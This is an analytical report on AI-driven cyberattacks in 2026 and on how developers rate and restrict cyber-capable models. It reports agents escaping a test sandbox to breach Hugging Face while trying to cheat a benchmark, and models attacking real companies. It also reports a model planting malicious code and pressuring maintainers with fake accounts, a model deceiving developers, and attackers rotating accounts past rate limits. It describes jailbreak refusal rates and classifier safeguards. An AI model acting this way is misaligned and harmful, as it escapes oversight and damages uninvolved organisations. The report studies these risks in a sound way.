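Perplexity's own agent software flagged the big sweep on the day it happened, but the attacker kept going. Whenever Perplexity's limits slowed one account down, the attacker switched to another, using more than 40 accounts and about 290 internet addresses in all. Infobae's *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas* (2026) reported that the probing did not stop until sometime between 6 and 8 November.

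This qualifies the earlier calculation about failed attempts, which assumed that an attack ends once defenders catch it. That makes sense for an intruder already inside a network, who could lose that access. But an attacker still outside the network with a free account loses almost nothing when the account stops working. Social platforms face the same problem because they also offer free accounts to nearly everyone.

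The same agents got further against two other companies. Perplexity discovered these campaigns after tracing the attack to a server with more than 10,000 publicly readable files. At the first company, the agent found a customer's login token that had been deleted from the company's code but remained in the code's history and still worked. The agent used it to take over the customer's workspace and obtained temporary cloud credentials. At the second, it got in through an exposed management interface on a demonstration system and collected passwords and other secrets. Neither company's credentials gave the attacker the model access that the campaign sought. Perplexity warned both companies on 4 November, while the attacks were still going on.

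The files also show that the agents needed little direction. In the campaign against the first company, the agent created 276 tasks on its own over 19.5 hours, with up to 14 running at once. Perplexity counted 37 times that the agent labelled a line of attack a dead end. Later tasks returned to 19 of those and tried something new.

Nearly all of this comes from Perplexity, which has an interest in showing that its security works and that its agent software caught the attack. The description of the two successful intrusions is probably more reliable than most such accounts because it comes from the attacker's own files. However, those files include the attacking agent's descriptions of its own work. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) says the attacking agent ran almost entirely on its own.

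The attack on an internet provider, which Microsoft described on 1 December, was much more successful. The provider ran a custom web application on one of its servers. About seven minutes after the first command Microsoft could recover, the attacker was querying subscriber records, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. The attacker also planted remote-control programs on three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). When a direct connection out of the network failed, the attacker built a relay through another machine within minutes.

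This attack matters for the platform scenario because the target was custom software, which most cyber ranges leave out, and because the attacker reached the personal details of ordinary users. The seven minutes don't include the time the attacker took to get in. Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI, a platform for automated security testing, because the compromised machines communicated with a server that hosted it, but stressed that this doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work. The speed and the constant adjustments after each failure look like an agent's work, but a skilled person with prepared scripts can also be fast.

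### Hugging Face and other stray agents

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which has many users and professional engineers, is the closest case to a break-in at a large platform. According to Epoch AI, the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards for a test, and nobody directed the attack.

The agents escaped a test environment that was less isolated than OpenAI had assumed. They took over a third party's machine and attacked Hugging Face from it. The web security company Akamai says the intrusion lasted two and a half days and involved 17,600 recorded actions, or about one every 12 seconds. By then the agents were deep inside Hugging Face's production environment.

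Access to production systems is the most serious of the five outcomes that "compromise" can mean, and no documented attack on a major social platform got that far. But such access can cover anything from one machine to all of them. Epoch AI's account doesn't mention any takeover of users' accounts or interruption to the site. The models would have had little use for either, because they were trying to cheat on a benchmark. An attacker with the same access and a different aim might have done much more damage, depending on which machines that access covered.

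The evidence is unusually good. OpenAI published an account of what went wrong on its side, and Hugging Face published a timeline of the commands on its side that included its own mistakes. Both companies had reasons to protect their reputations, but each could contradict the other's account.

The security company Sophos argued that the agents used familiar techniques: they exploited a vulnerability, stole credentials, and used them to move to other machines. Some of the flaws were new, but a defence that limits what stolen credentials can do would still have helped.

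Hugging Face lets outsiders upload models and run programs, which probably gives an attacker more ways to attack it than a social platform for posts and photos would. It is also a much smaller company than Meta.

After the breach, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own security test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found six that led to break-ins at three real organisations. The Blaze, a conservative US outlet, describes them in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and reached a production database with several hundred rows of data. In the fifth, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, where the package captured credentials that let the model go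 further. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application, partly with credentials that the company had left on a public debugging page.

These cases are better evidence of capability than of intent. The models had been given a hacking task and had internet access that they weren't supposed to have, and they often concluded that the real systems were part of the exercise. The cases also came from only six of 141,006 runs. But the models did get into the systems of three organisations that nobody had chosen as easy targets, and at least one of them worked in security.

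Another stray agent tried deception, with less success. During AISI's tests in July, Mythos 5 couldn't solve a challenge within the rules, so it tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainers. *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* (Lake, 2026) reports that the maintainers refused. GPT-6 Astra had deceived developers in a simulation, so their refusal is a small piece of evidence that real developers are harder to fool. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack", even after Anthropic told the model that it was dealing with real people.

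### PHP2Shell: a flaw in much of the web

In October 2026, AI helped to find two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. About 70% of websites whose server language is known use it. The flaws, which security companies called PHP2Shell, had been in the software for more than a decade and could let an attacker take control of a server remotely.

Defenders found the flaws first, as far as anyone knows. According to Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's models, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, used in-house ones. People had suggested as early as 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work. The models therefore seem to have succeeded at something human experts had tried and given up on, although people at both firms directed the search.

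Details of the exploit leaked before the PHP Foundation had a fix ready, and OpenAI announced on the same day that it had found critical flaws in PHP, which drew even more attention. The fix came out on 21 October but didn't cover older versions at first. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies took dozens of websites offline while they updated them.

Sundararajan repeats a claim by the head of Cloudflare, which protects websites, that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions afterwards. The attempts before the leak are puzzling, because OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Some attackers may already have known about the flaws. Cloudflare may also have counted general probing of PHP sites that only resembled the new attack.

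It isn't known how many sites attackers got into, or how often AI helped them. On 21 October the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it hadn't yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. Five days later it added them to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, and gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Meanwhile, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and security staff had to check each one. Otto reports that most were probably AI-generated.

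No large social platform appears to have reported a breach through PHP2Shell. Scribner's examples of PHP users are Wikipedia, WordPress blogs and shopping sites. Facebook began as a PHP site, but Meta has since moved it to Hack, an offshoot of PHP that runs on Meta's own engine. The PHP2Shell flaws were mistakes in how PHP handles memory, and a separate engine wouldn't necessarily share them. Instagram has long run mostly on Python. Facebook's and Instagram's main services were therefore probably safe, but companies of that size also run blogs, recruitment pages and sites from businesses they acquired, and some of those may well use PHP. Tumblr, a smaller social network, has historically run on PHP and may have had more to fix.

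### How the victims' defences compare with a platform's

Most of the agents' victims were easier targets than a major platform's main systems. The table pairs each weakness that agents used, or seemed built to use, with the most similar documented case at a social platform or one of its suppliers.

| Weakness | Where agents used it | Nearest platform case |
|---|---|---|
| Old credential that still worked | The first company in the Perplexity files | Double Counter, 2026 |
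| Exposed or forgotten system | The second company in the Perplexity files; a control panel in the Cairn campaign | Double Counter, 2026 |
| A supplier's systems | Possibly the Cummins website | Discord's support contractor, 2025 |
| Known flaw without the fix installed | PaperCut customers; exploit_agent's intended targets | None among the documented cases |
| Previously unknown flaw | Hugging Face | Facebook, 2018 |

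The first three rows describe problems at suppliers more than at the platforms. Double Counter and Discord's contractor were small compared with the platforms they served, and their security was closer to that of the companies in the Cairn campaign. An agent that can search a thousand sites for forgotten systems would be well suited to finding the weakest of a platform's many suppliers.

A platform's own systems are probably closer to Perplexity's, or better. Large platforms have dealt with fake accounts and automated traffic for years, and they employ people to investigate both. The agents in these cases made that job easier because, as GTIG puts it, current attack harnesses "trade stealth for velocity". Tens of thousands of requests in a few minutes, many to addresses that don't exist, would stand out even on a busy site. GTIG expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve.

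However, size and professional staff didn't fully protect the other victims. Deere and Cummins are large companies with plenty to spend on security, and the agents still found peripheral websites to attack. A major platform has more of these than either company. But getting from a support page or a vendor's website to anything important is most of the difficulty in the platform scenario, and the Cairn campaign doesn't establish how often an agent can do it.

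## Does the lack of an AI-led platform breach show that models cannot do it?

As of early December 2026, no AI-led breach of a major social platform has been publicly reported. This is only weak evidence that models can't carry one out, because even if a model could, a year could easily pass without a breach that the public hears about.

A false alarm came in mid-November, when links in old X posts by Donald Trump, Burger King and McDonald's began sending readers to unrelated pages, including a Wikipedia article on Nazi concentration camps. The headline of an Azerbaijani news item, Report's *Аккаунты известных личностей и компаний в Х подверглись хакерской атаке* (2026), described a hacker attack on the accounts, but its text explains that nobody had broken into them. The posts used links shortened by the service Bitly, and somebody had found a way to reuse old ones and point them elsewhere.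 Алиев, in *Глобальная волна кибератак*, relays a professor's warning that AI could search for such links automatically, but nobody has established who was responsible.

### Why the silence might mean something

Large platforms are attractive targets, and attackers had plenty of agents to use against them in 2026. One hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a finding by the security research team Unit 42 that agents had helped an attacker breach a company network in under ten hours, compressing weeks of work into a day. Agents also reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

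If models were as good at hacking as some people claim, someone would surely have used one to attack Instagram or X by now, and a hijacked presidential account would be hard to miss. Price can't be much of an obstacle either, since a typical run against AISI's hardened test network cost $168.

The lack of an AI-led breach is strongest as evidence against the biggest claims. If a model could "hack into basically anything", a platform would be an easy target, and a year without such a breach would be hard to explain. But it is very weak evidence against the more modest claim that a strong model gives a skilled team a small chance of getting in.

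### Doubts about the models

Some sceptics doubt that the models are as capable as their developers claim. Newport wrote that there was no evidence yet that Mythos had significantly changed the dangers language models already posed. He thought early independent tests made Mythos look like Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. AISI's results are hard to reconcile with that view, because Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack that Opus 4.6 never completed.

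The Hacker News' *Why AI Does Not Need to be Innovative to be Dangerous* (2026) raises a more theoretical doubt, that language models predict the most likely outcome while hacking depends on spotting the unlikely one. The article also reports that "AI attacks" appeared mostly in social media posts, not in data from the researchers' own security products. But it was written in April. By November, other researchers had watched agents at work on attackers' own servers, and models had found zero-days in widely used software, so the theory doesn't seem to have held up.

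Jericho (2026), who works on vulnerability databases, pointed out in *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of "thousands" of serious flaws from 198 that people had reviewed. The celebrated 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine. Mythos also failed to exploit any of the remotely triggerable flaws it found in the Linux kernel, even after several thousand scans. Jericho was still impressed by Anthropic's report that Mythos had combined up to four flaws to take control of a Linux machine, if true.

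Thomas Ptacek, posting as tptacek on the forum Hacker News, sharply criticized a BBC article that featured Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. He wrote that the article's sentiment was "diametrically opposite" to that of vulnerability researchers. According to him, they overwhelmingly expected frontier models to find a flood of critical flaws, and disagreed only about whether Mythos was a big step beyond the models just before it. He later added that Khlaaf was a serious researcher, but that software security wasn't her field.

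We can't tell from her field whether she was right. Ptacek's better argument is that other people had checked. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had shown an audience that a model could find zero-days when simply asked to. Another forum user, adrian_b, didn't believe it, because Anthropic's report described many runs per file with increasingly specific requests. Ptacek replied that he had reproduced the result, as had half the vulnerability researchers in the room, and that the security firm Calif had done so about ten times. He agreed that it took many runs, usually one per file, so part of the dispute was about what counts as simply asking.

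thezvi, in a passage that a reader posted under Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), thought there should be "zero skepticism" about an overall step change. Where finding flaws in readable code is concerned, Ptacek and thezvi seem to have been right. But a platform keeps most of its code private, and finding a flaw is only the start of a breach.

### Doubts about the risk

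Other sceptics, such as Justin Elze of the security company TrustedSec, accept that the models are good but doubt that this matters much. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Elze (2026) called Mythos "legitimately impressive" and said that anyone pretending otherwise was coping. But he argued that most organisations are still breached through stolen passwords, phishing, exposed equipment and flaws that have been public for months. These simple methods are enough for a ransomware gang, which needs only one way in that works.

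Elze also explained why a large number of new flaws doesn't lead to a large number of breaches. A flaw matters only if an attacker can reach it with the resources they are willing to spend. Many flaws are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine or has got past the email filters and login checks.

Elze expected the models to help attackers exploit known flaws that organisations had been slow to fix, and to help them advance after gaining a first foothold. The PaperCut attacks in August matched his expectations. They began four days after the flaws became public, and the attacker went from a foothold to administrator control of a network within minutes, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. If Elze is right, attacks that use new flaws in major platforms should be among the last to show the effect of better models.

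George Hotz, the first person to unlock an iPhone, was calm for a different reason. In a LinkedIn post reported in Telecom Live's *Why Anthropic and everyone else ‘scared’ of the company’s latest AI model*, he claimed he could find zero-days faster and more cheaply than Mythos if it weren't for restrictions on bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). He offered to produce one zero-day every day until the next major model came out.

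Hotz's offer isn't a demonstration, and he is far from a typical programmer. But if he is right that zero-days are "not that hard to find in most software", people with his skills could have been breaking into all sorts of systems for years, and the shortage of spectacular breaches would mostly show how few of them want to. That would undermine both the panic about Mythos and the argument that models can't breach a major platform because none has done so.

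### Other explanations for the silence

One explanation is Hotz's point that few skilled people are willing to commit the crime. Someone who can find a new flaw in a platform can usually earn good money legally, and the organiser of the 2020 Twitter hack got three years in custody for a scam that raised a little over $100,000. This explanation becomes weaker as agents improve, because they reduce the skill an attacker needs. Governments have the skill and little fear of arrest, but a government that wants private messages has good reason to keep secret how it got them.

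Developers also restrict access to their strongest models, so the people most eager to misuse them may not have them. Criminals do steal access to models and resell it through underground shops, and Google's investigators saw victims receive fraudulent bills of more than $100,000 a day, according to TechRadar. But a public model's safeguards normally still apply when access is stolen.

Willison (2026) quotes Ptacek's hunch that a 2025 open-weight model with a good harness could hack into most networks. If Ptacek is right, restrictions on access can't explain much of the lack of AI-led platform breaches, since anyone could have downloaded a good enough model a year ago. To defend both his hunch and the restrictions explanation, someone would have to argue that the big platforms are harder to break into than most networks. That is plausible, but it concedes part of the sceptic's case that models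 can't do it.

Platforms can also use the same models to find their flaws first. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos and fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them, as Schneier noted. A platform has a further advantage because it can show a model its private code. Elze offers a precedent for an attack that faded because the targets changed, and not because the attackers lost skill. Thieves repeatedly stole card data from big American retailers such as Target and Home Depot, until chip cards and better encryption made the data much less useful to them.

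Strong defences could prevent a breach even if models are very good at finding flaws. But if the defences are that strong, the claim that models can break into Instagram as it is now defended is false.

Easier targets probably also pay better. The agents in the Cairn campaign breached more than 100 companies, and some of the break-ins cost only about $50. Some victims lost as much as $1 million in stolen computing and model access before they stopped the theft. Even someone who wants to influence a platform's users doesn't need to break in. Google found a contractor building a system to manage more than 100,000 accounts, with agents running thousands of fake personas.

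Finally, a breach may already have happened without the public knowing, or without anyone knowing that a model was involved. The attack on Perplexity peaked on 2 November, and the company announced it a month later. It still hasn't named the two other companies the agent got into, and it thinks the server it found was almost certainly only part of a larger operation, NDTV Profit reported. Intruders used Instagram's recovery tool for nearly seven weeks before Meta noticed, and Meta says it doesn't know what information they viewed, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*.

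John Hultquist of Google called the AI-built zero-day exploit that his team reported in May "the tip of the iceberg". IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* reports his warning that others are probably already out there. Google sells protection against such attacks, but Jericho's figures also suggest that the public record is incomplete. In April the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers had exploited held 1,559 entries, while the private database VulnDB listed 7,014. VulnDB had added almost 3,000 since the start of 2025, partly because its staff had searched for older cases.

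Secrecy can't fully explain the lack of reports, though. A platform might not notice the theft of private messages for months, but it could hardly hide a fake announcement from a president's account. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against breaches the public would see than against hidden theft.

### How far a quiet year should change our minds

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on these explanations. Let p be our probability, before the year begins, that models can breach a major platform. Let k be the probability that the public would hear of an AI-led breach within the year if they can. If models can't do it, assume that there will be no such breach to hear about. After a quiet year, the probability that models can do it is:

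p(1 − k) / (p(1 − k) + 1 − p)

If someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that models can do it, how far a year without an observed breach should lower that estimate depends on k, the chance that we would have seen one if models could do it. If k is 10%, the estimate falls to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. If k is 80%, it falls to 0.10/0.60, or about 17%. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore agree about everything that happened in 2026 and still draw very different conclusions because they disagree about k.

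Breaches by human attackers give us a rough estimate of how often to expect one. People can breach a platform through its own code, as they did with MySpace in 2005 and Facebook in 2018. Two well-documented cases in about 21 years suggest roughly a 10% chance per year, though a fuller list of breaches would raise this somewhat. In most years nobody heard of such a breach, and it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that people couldn't do it.

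So if capable models added only about as much danger as the world's existing hackers, k would be around 10%. The sceptic can fairly reply that a capable model should create many more hackers. If the danger were ten times as great, we would expect about one breach a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 61%. A year without a breach would then lower a 50% probability that models can do it to about 28%.

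It is hard for k to reach 80% because somebody has to try, the attempt has to work, the breach has to become public, and the evidence has to show that a model led it. Each of these would need a chance of about 95%, given the ones before it. At 90% each, k would be about 66%, and at 50% each, it would be about 6%.

The strongest models have also been available for less than a year. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If k, the chance that we would have seen a breach if models could carry one out, is 80% over a year and the risk is constant, it is about 33% over three months. Three months without a known breach would then lower a 50% estimate that models can do it only to about 40%.

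These inputs are assumed rather than measured, but I think the lower values of k are more realistic for 2026 because many separate things have to happen before the public hears about a breach.

### A breach that would prove little

News next month of an AI-assisted breach would be weak evidence that models can breach platforms if the attackers got in by deceiving an employee, as attackers did at Twitter. People can do that without a capable model, so the breach would be nearly as likely if models couldn't breach platforms. Suppose its probability were 12% if they can and 10% if they can't. The news would then raise a 50% estimate that they can to only about 55%.

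A reported breach through a new flaw that a model had found by itself would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the probability of such a report were 5% if models can do it and 0.1% if they can't, to allow for a mistake or a hoax. The same 50% would then rise to about 98%.

Headlines about the Instagram takeovers could easily mislead. Cawley (2026), in *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI*, first stated that hackers had used AI to get into the accounts, then explained that they had used only a simple prompt to Meta's chatbot, not an advanced model. Алиев wrote months later that they had fooled the chatbot with deepfake video. That would mean the hackers used an AI tool of their own, but neither version requires a model that can find a flaw in software.

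### What would make a breach informative

Five facts would matter most.

| Fact | Would tell us little | Would tell us a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A deceived employee or a stolen password | A flaw in the platform's own software |
| Human help | An expert picked the weak point and corrected the model | A person set the goal, and the records show no further direction |
| Model | Somebody inferred AI use from the style of the code | A named model, with its harness and safeguards described |
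| Cost | The price of the successful attempt alone | The full bill, including failed attempts |
| Novelty of the flaw | A public flaw with a fix available | A flaw that nobody had reported before |

No single party is likely to have all of this. The platform can see which commands reached its servers, but it may not know who or what chose them. The model's developer can see the instructions, unless the attacker ran an open-weight model privately. Only the attacker knows about failed attempts that nobody else noticed, which is why servers that attackers carelessly left exposed have been so useful to researchers.

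Most of these facts are known for the Hugging Face breach because both companies published records. How far the intruder got matters too. Moyo (2026) reported in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. An equivalent breach of a social platform would be very serious, but it wouldn't give the intruder control of everyone's account.

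### Compared with a controlled test

A controlled test provides most of the facts in the table. The testers know which model they used, what it cost and how much help it had, and they can repeat the test and count the failures. We know that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardened network because AISI published that result along with the successes.

Real attacks are much harder to count. A successful breach could be the attacker's first attempt or the thousandth, and the success rate would be very different in each case. The failed attack on Perplexity is a rare public exception. Because we know that somebody tried, it is better evidence than an absence of reported breaches. But it is weak evidence about the strongest models, because the attacker wanted credentials for two frontier models, which suggests that the agent may have been running on something weaker.

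A real breach involves a real target, with private code, an odd mixture of old and new systems, and staff who may notice the intruder. A test network with none of these can't show whether a platform would withstand an attack. A good test is better evidence of a model's skill than almost any breach, but one well-documented breach could outweigh a long series of tests in judging whether a particular platform's defences are good enough.

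A platform could get much of the benefit of both by letting testers run a frontier model against its live systems without warning the security staff on duty. AISI did something fairly close to this when it had several models attack its own research platform. The result would be informative even if the model failed, provided that the testers gave it enough time and the platform published the result. Companies have a reason to publish only the tests they pass, so an outside body would probably have to commit, before the test began, to publishing the result.

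## How do developers decide who gets the strongest cyber capabilities?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic kept their strongest cyber capabilities from most customers. If a platform's security team wanted to test its own systems with a frontier model that wouldn't refuse the task, it would have to apply for access or hope that the developer selected the platform.

A developer decides how to release a model in roughly five steps. It first builds a threat model, which describes how an attacker could use an AI model to do severe harm. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has to add safeguards. Next it collects evidence on whether the new model crosses that threshold, and builds the safeguards if it does. Finally, it decides what to release and to whom. Every step involves judgement, and the developer makes nearly all of the judgements itself.

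### From threat model to threshold

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains how the forum's members approach the first two steps. The developer picks an attacker, a target and a kind of damage, often starting from past disasters such as the Morris worm of 1988. The developer then lists the steps the attacker would have to complete and looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers today and that a model might make easy. The developer should then concentrate its tests and safeguards on those bottlenecks.

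How well a developer's safeguards protect a social platform depends largely on which part of an attack the developer thinks is hardest. The hard part of the 2018 Facebook breach was combining bugs, while the hard part of the 2020 Twitter breach was deceiving employees over the phone. A developer that worries only about exploits will test for them and block requests for them, but its safeguards might do little to stop someone who wants a more convincing phone script.

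According to the Frontier Model Forum, most thresholds address the risk that a model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or could carry out a whole attack by itself. The frameworks generally have no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the Forum accepts that these groups may be able to do the most harm. The thresholds could therefore miss a government that wants dissidents' private messages, at least if the model only makes its experts faster.

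### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

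OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition of Critical. A model reaches that level if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

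OpenAI can't release a High model until its safeguards have made severe harm sufficiently unlikely. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also meet that standard during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

A model that could breach a hardened platform unaided would almost certainly be rated High, and probably Critical, because it would have carried out a whole attack on a hardened target. The Critical rating could be disputed because it requires a new strategy, and posing as the help desk is not new. The condition about zero-days fits less well because it requires success against many critical systems, and a social platform is only one system and arguably not a critical one.

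A model rated below Critical may still be able to break into a real platform, so a High rating gives a platform's security team little reassurance. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High because, in its tests, Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. Yet Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI still listed it as High the following month. The rating is consistent with the break-in if the other, more capable model did the hardest parts, or if Hugging Face wasn't hardened in OpenAI's sense.

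### Where other developers draw the line

The Forum collected its members' thresholds as they stood in mid-February 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month, so the current wording may differ. The last column is an interpretation, because none of these developers has published a ruling on the platform scenario.

| Developer | Cyber threshold in February 2026 | Would a model that breaches a hardened platform unaided cross it? |
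|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-day exploit chains or running extensive intrusions that are hard to detect | Probably, though quiet theft of data may not count as destructive |
| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Depends on how much harm such breaches would do |
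| Meta | Compromises a well-protected corporate-scale network from start to finish, for example one with all updates installed and multi-factor login | Yes |
| Amazon | Enables a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate exploits for them | Yes, if the way in was a new flaw |

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the threshold closest to the scenario. A tester could check it fairly directly by building the kind of network it describes and seeing whether the model gets control of it. Meta has a separate threshold for widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud, so it at least considers some harms that don't require an exploit.

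Google's threshold depends on an estimate of harm. Stealing a few dozen private inboxes probably wouldn't meet it, while being able to take over any emergency service's account during a disaster might. Google's threshold is harder to test than Meta's, but it has the advantage of covering a crude attack that does enormous damage.

Words such as "significantly" and "sufficient" leave a lot to the developer's judgment. The Forum acknowledges that its members haven't agreed on what counts as significant uplift, and that there is little consensus on what makes a target well protected. Two companies could therefore test the same model and classify it differently without either breaking its own rules.

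### How Astra became Critical

OpenAI was preparing for these levels before it had proof that a model had reached them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could be High. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High. This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI had shown that the model reached that level, because it can apply a level's safeguards as a precaution.

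OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights (the parameters a thief would need to run a copy). It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

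By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was in fact Critical. The main evidence was its working exploits for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Two products are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have read its condition in the way that made Astra easier to classify as Critical, or to have given weight to the other tests.

Irregular, an outside tester, saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, and the result was the same for Astra's successor in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI nevertheless rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical.

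Leaning towards the higher level seems sensible. If OpenAI rates a model too high, it loses some sales and annoys some researchers, whereas a Critical model released as an ordinary one could do severe harm. But a Critical rating also benefits the company by advertising how powerful the model is. People had already suspected Anthropic of marketing when it withheld Mythos Preview.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. That is quick for a level no model had reached before, although the company had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February. Critical is the highest level on the scale, and thezvi suggested in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that there should perhaps be a further level to test for, because the current ones can no longer measure how much a new model has improved.

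### What a developer can release

Once a developer decides that a model is dangerous, it can restrict who gets the model, what the model will do for them, or both.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. They received it under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. No one else could use the model, even for harmless tasks such as drafting an email. This kind of restriction is simple to explain and fairly simple to enforce, but it also shuts out nearly all defenders.

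By June Anthropic was offering the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had the full safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was restricted to a few dozen organisations that Anthropic had picked. Because Fable contains the same knowledge of hacking as Mythos, its safeguards have to hold up against anyone who opens an account.

OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release the model first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its security programme, and then to paying customers over the following days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the general release left out the advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI reserved for a small group of testers.

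OpenAI also trains separate models for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reported that the model completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, far more than the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because general models often refuse such requests. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High.

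Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November, is rated Critical. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays OpenAI's claim that the model also outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in tests where it couldn't see the source code. An outsider attacking a platform wouldn't see the source code either, so this result is one of the more relevant reasons for keeping the model from the public. The case for giving it to defenders is also strong, because researchers had already used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

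### The layers of restriction

Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into helping), Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that attacker models generated the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models and that it ran the test without its other safeguards, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

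Refusals alone wouldn't be enough to stop a persistent attacker, which helps explain why OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried five would have about a 36% chance of at least one success.

Refusals inconvenience security researchers most, because their questions can look just like an attacker's. GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI responded by making GPT-6.2 refuse more. As a result, Infobae reported, the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than Astra even for security work that OpenAI permits.

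An attacker who gets the model to help still has to get past the cyber classifiers. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse as it works. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might also stop legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear to involve security and some long-running agent tasks.

OpenAI's systems monitor each account's conversations over time, because someone who spreads a harmful project over many conversations may never write a message that looks alarming by itself. If the systems mark an account as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests from it. This could be unfair to a student who has spent a month asking about malware for a course.

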